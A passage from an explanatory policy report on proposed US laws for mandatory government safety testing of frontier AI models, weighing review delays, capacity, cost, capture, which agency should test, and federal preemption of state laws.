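According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA its model before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. It would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

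This would fix the main weakness of Executive Order 14409, which is that developers can ignore the NSA. The order's other weaknesses would largely remain, because the NSA would still do the testing and look mainly for dangers that experts already know about. The bill's reviews also come before deployment, so they could miss a model that a company used only in its own laboratory.

### Is compulsion worth the cost?

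The strongest argument for mandatory testing and reporting is that it would cover developers with something to hide, who have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary system. Voluntary cooperation can also put a company at a disadvantage, because waiting 30 days for a government review gives its competitors 30 days to catch up. Requiring every company to wait would remove that disadvantage.

Developers might also prefer a law to the threat of another private letter like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. A law could state which models need a review, how long the review may take and what happens afterward. It would give the government more formal power, but might make its use of that power more predictable.

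It's less clear that legal requirements would make companies candid. A law can force a developer to hand over a model more easily than it can force engineers to mention odd behavior they've noticed, and lawyers may advise them to answer only the questions that officials ask. The center found the ChatGPT Agent flaws through close voluntary cooperation with OpenAI. A sensible law would probably require access to models and a short list of facts, while protecting any other information companies volunteer. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on the requirements, and H.R. 9363 is stronger on the protections.

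#### Delay

Opponents worry that reviews will slow American companies down. In hacking, closed models lead open-weight ones by about four to seven months, so a full 60-day review would use up roughly 30% to 50% of that lead. The company could keep developing its next model during the review, but customers would have to wait, including those who want the model to defend their own networks. Early access for the executive order's trusted partners could reduce the harm from that delay.

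A shortage of reviewers would be a bigger problem. Suppose six developers each release eight new or substantially modified models a year, or 48 in total. If every review takes 30 days, the NSA would need about

48 × 30 / 365 ≈ 4

review teams working all year, and about eight if every review takes 60 days. With only three teams and 30-day reviews, it could finish about 36 of the 48. The other quarter could go out untested, because the bill allows release when the government misses its deadline. That rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that Congress could weaken the law just by underfunding the reviewers.

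#### Cost

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act's top level applies to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. An audit that cost $10 million, as much as the center's annual budget, would add 0.3% to that yearly spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the bill, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only a handful of companies and spares startups.

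#### Capture and political misuse

A regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. Frontier developers have the best researchers, know the most about their own models and can offer officials well-paid jobs. They may also push for tests that their models already pass. This could happen in a voluntary system too, but it would matter more under a legal duty, because a company could cite passing the required test as a defense when something goes wrong.

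The opposite danger is that officials will use the power against companies they dislike. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes this hard to dismiss. The American AI Security Act's deadlines would help, since the NSA couldn't delay a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But a company might have trouble challenging a recommendation based on a classified test, so a judge or a panel of outside experts with security clearances would need to see the evidence.

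The argument for mandatory access to the most capable models seems stronger than the argument against it, provided that the law sets deadlines and allows appeals. Routinely blocking releases is harder to justify, because the tests are imprecise and a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Blocking a release makes the most sense where a mistake would be irreversible, as with a dangerous open-weight model.

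None of this would do much about unforeseen risks. A duty to search records and report anything unexpected would probably help more than a longer list of tests.

### Who should do the testing?

#### The Commerce Department

Giving the center legal powers would be the quickest way to start mandatory testing. It already has staff who know how to test models and agreements with five developers. As a civilian office, it can also publish more than an intelligence agency can, when officials allow it.

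But the center's position in the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest, because the department also promotes American AI abroad. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this, because the commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary and so would still control both the testers and trade policy. A separate budget and a legal duty to publish would help more than a new title. The bill's predecessor, a discussion draft from June called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given the center the oversight role and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is ten times the center's present funding. H.R. 9363 would authorize only a fifth as much per year as the draft.

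#### The NSA or the Energy Department

The NSA could check things that no civilian or private tester can, but its secrecy would leave the public knowing less than it does now. Because the agency also breaks into foreign networks, it might want to use a model's hacking ability, which would complicate its advice on whether to reduce it.

The Energy Department is another candidate. Its laboratories have long tested dangerous technology that they can't discuss in public. Under S. 2938, a Senate bill quoted by Congress.wiki, the department would run an evaluation program for advanced AI. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would use the laboratories' strengths in nuclear and biological science, but it would separate the work from the center's existing agreements and staff.

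#### An independent agency

A separate agency could avoid the Commerce Department's trade interests and the NSA's interest in hacking. Congress could give it several commissioners from both parties, serving fixed terms. In December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) proposed an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks. It would also have banned the deployment of risky models. The bill died when that Congress ended.

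H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department.

An independent agency would need years to hire staff and earn developers' trust. Independence would protect its testers from a commerce secretary who disliked a result, but Congress would still control its funding, and a hostile majority could close it, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment.

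#### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors can pay more than the government and hire foreign researchers more easily. They could also grow faster than a federal office, which matters if many models need reviews. Fathom, a nonprofit that accepts no money from AI companies, developed the idea of licensed verifiers. It has promoted the idea across the country and welcomed the FRONTIER Act.

The obvious weakness is that the developer pays the auditor. For its annual audits, the FRONTIER Act forbids the two from having a financial stake in each other, but an auditor who is too strict may still lose the next contract. The threat of losing a license discourages leniency only if the government notices bad audits. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go for years without an obvious failure. As a remedy, the under secretary could assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.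 This would not resolve Gottheimer's objection that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

#### Dividing the work

These options could be combined. The center could test models and publish results, the NSA and the Energy Department could handle classified questions, and private auditors could check whether companies follow their own safety plans. This is probably better than any single option because each body would do what it does best and might catch problems that another missed. But it would cost more, developers would have to deal with several organizations, and someone would have to decide what happens when those organizations disagree. None of the three bills combines all of these roles.

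### Should federal law override state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed the only US laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models. A federal law could preempt, or replace, these state laws.

The argument for preemption is fairly strong in this area. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so it can't easily follow three conflicting rules on training. The federal government also knows more about weapons and foreign hackers than any state does. Supporters of the June draft included two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

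For three years, that draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could preempt the frontier laws of all three states but would spare laws on subjects such as companion chatbots. Trahan's office said the frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them.

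Critics replied that Congress would be replacing existing protections with ones that might not work. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

The details give his argument some support. The draft allowed 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those deadlines match California's, but New York's law allows only 72 hours for any critical incident. However, the draft also required audits by licensed auditors every six months. The FRONTIER Act later reduced this to a yearly audit for large developers, with continuing assessment for the largest.

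Illinois has already adopted an audit requirement. Congress would remove that check if it overrode the state's law with a weaker duty or none. Illinois could also lose its audits for a year if preemption began at once, because the FRONTIER Act's July text would make the first federal plans and audits due a year after the bill became law. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

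Trahan's reported rewrite would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could still go further, which would answer Carson's objection, but companies would again face several sets of rules. State officials could also enforce their own laws as a backup if a future under secretary stopped enforcing the federal one. The FRONTIER Act already provides part of this backup, because state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce the federal penalties.

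### What could pass?

A law in December 2026 looks unlikely. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, he and Trahan disagreed about the bill.

Congress usually passes a defense bill at the end of the year, and members often attach other measures to it. The AI additions that Lau and colleagues describe for this year's bill concern advanced chip exports to China rather than model testing. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the previous defense bill also failed.

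Like the incident-reporting bills, these three will expire in early January unless they become law. Democrats will then have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI, so a mandatory testing law probably needs either his consent or to be part of a larger bill he wants to sign.

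In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats have signaled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reporting to be mandatory and the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

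Democrats haven't settled who will write the law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Gottheimer wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure. Republicans are probably most likely to vote for a bill on those issues, so the first law may well require tests for hacking and weapons risks before Congress agrees on how to learn about other risks.
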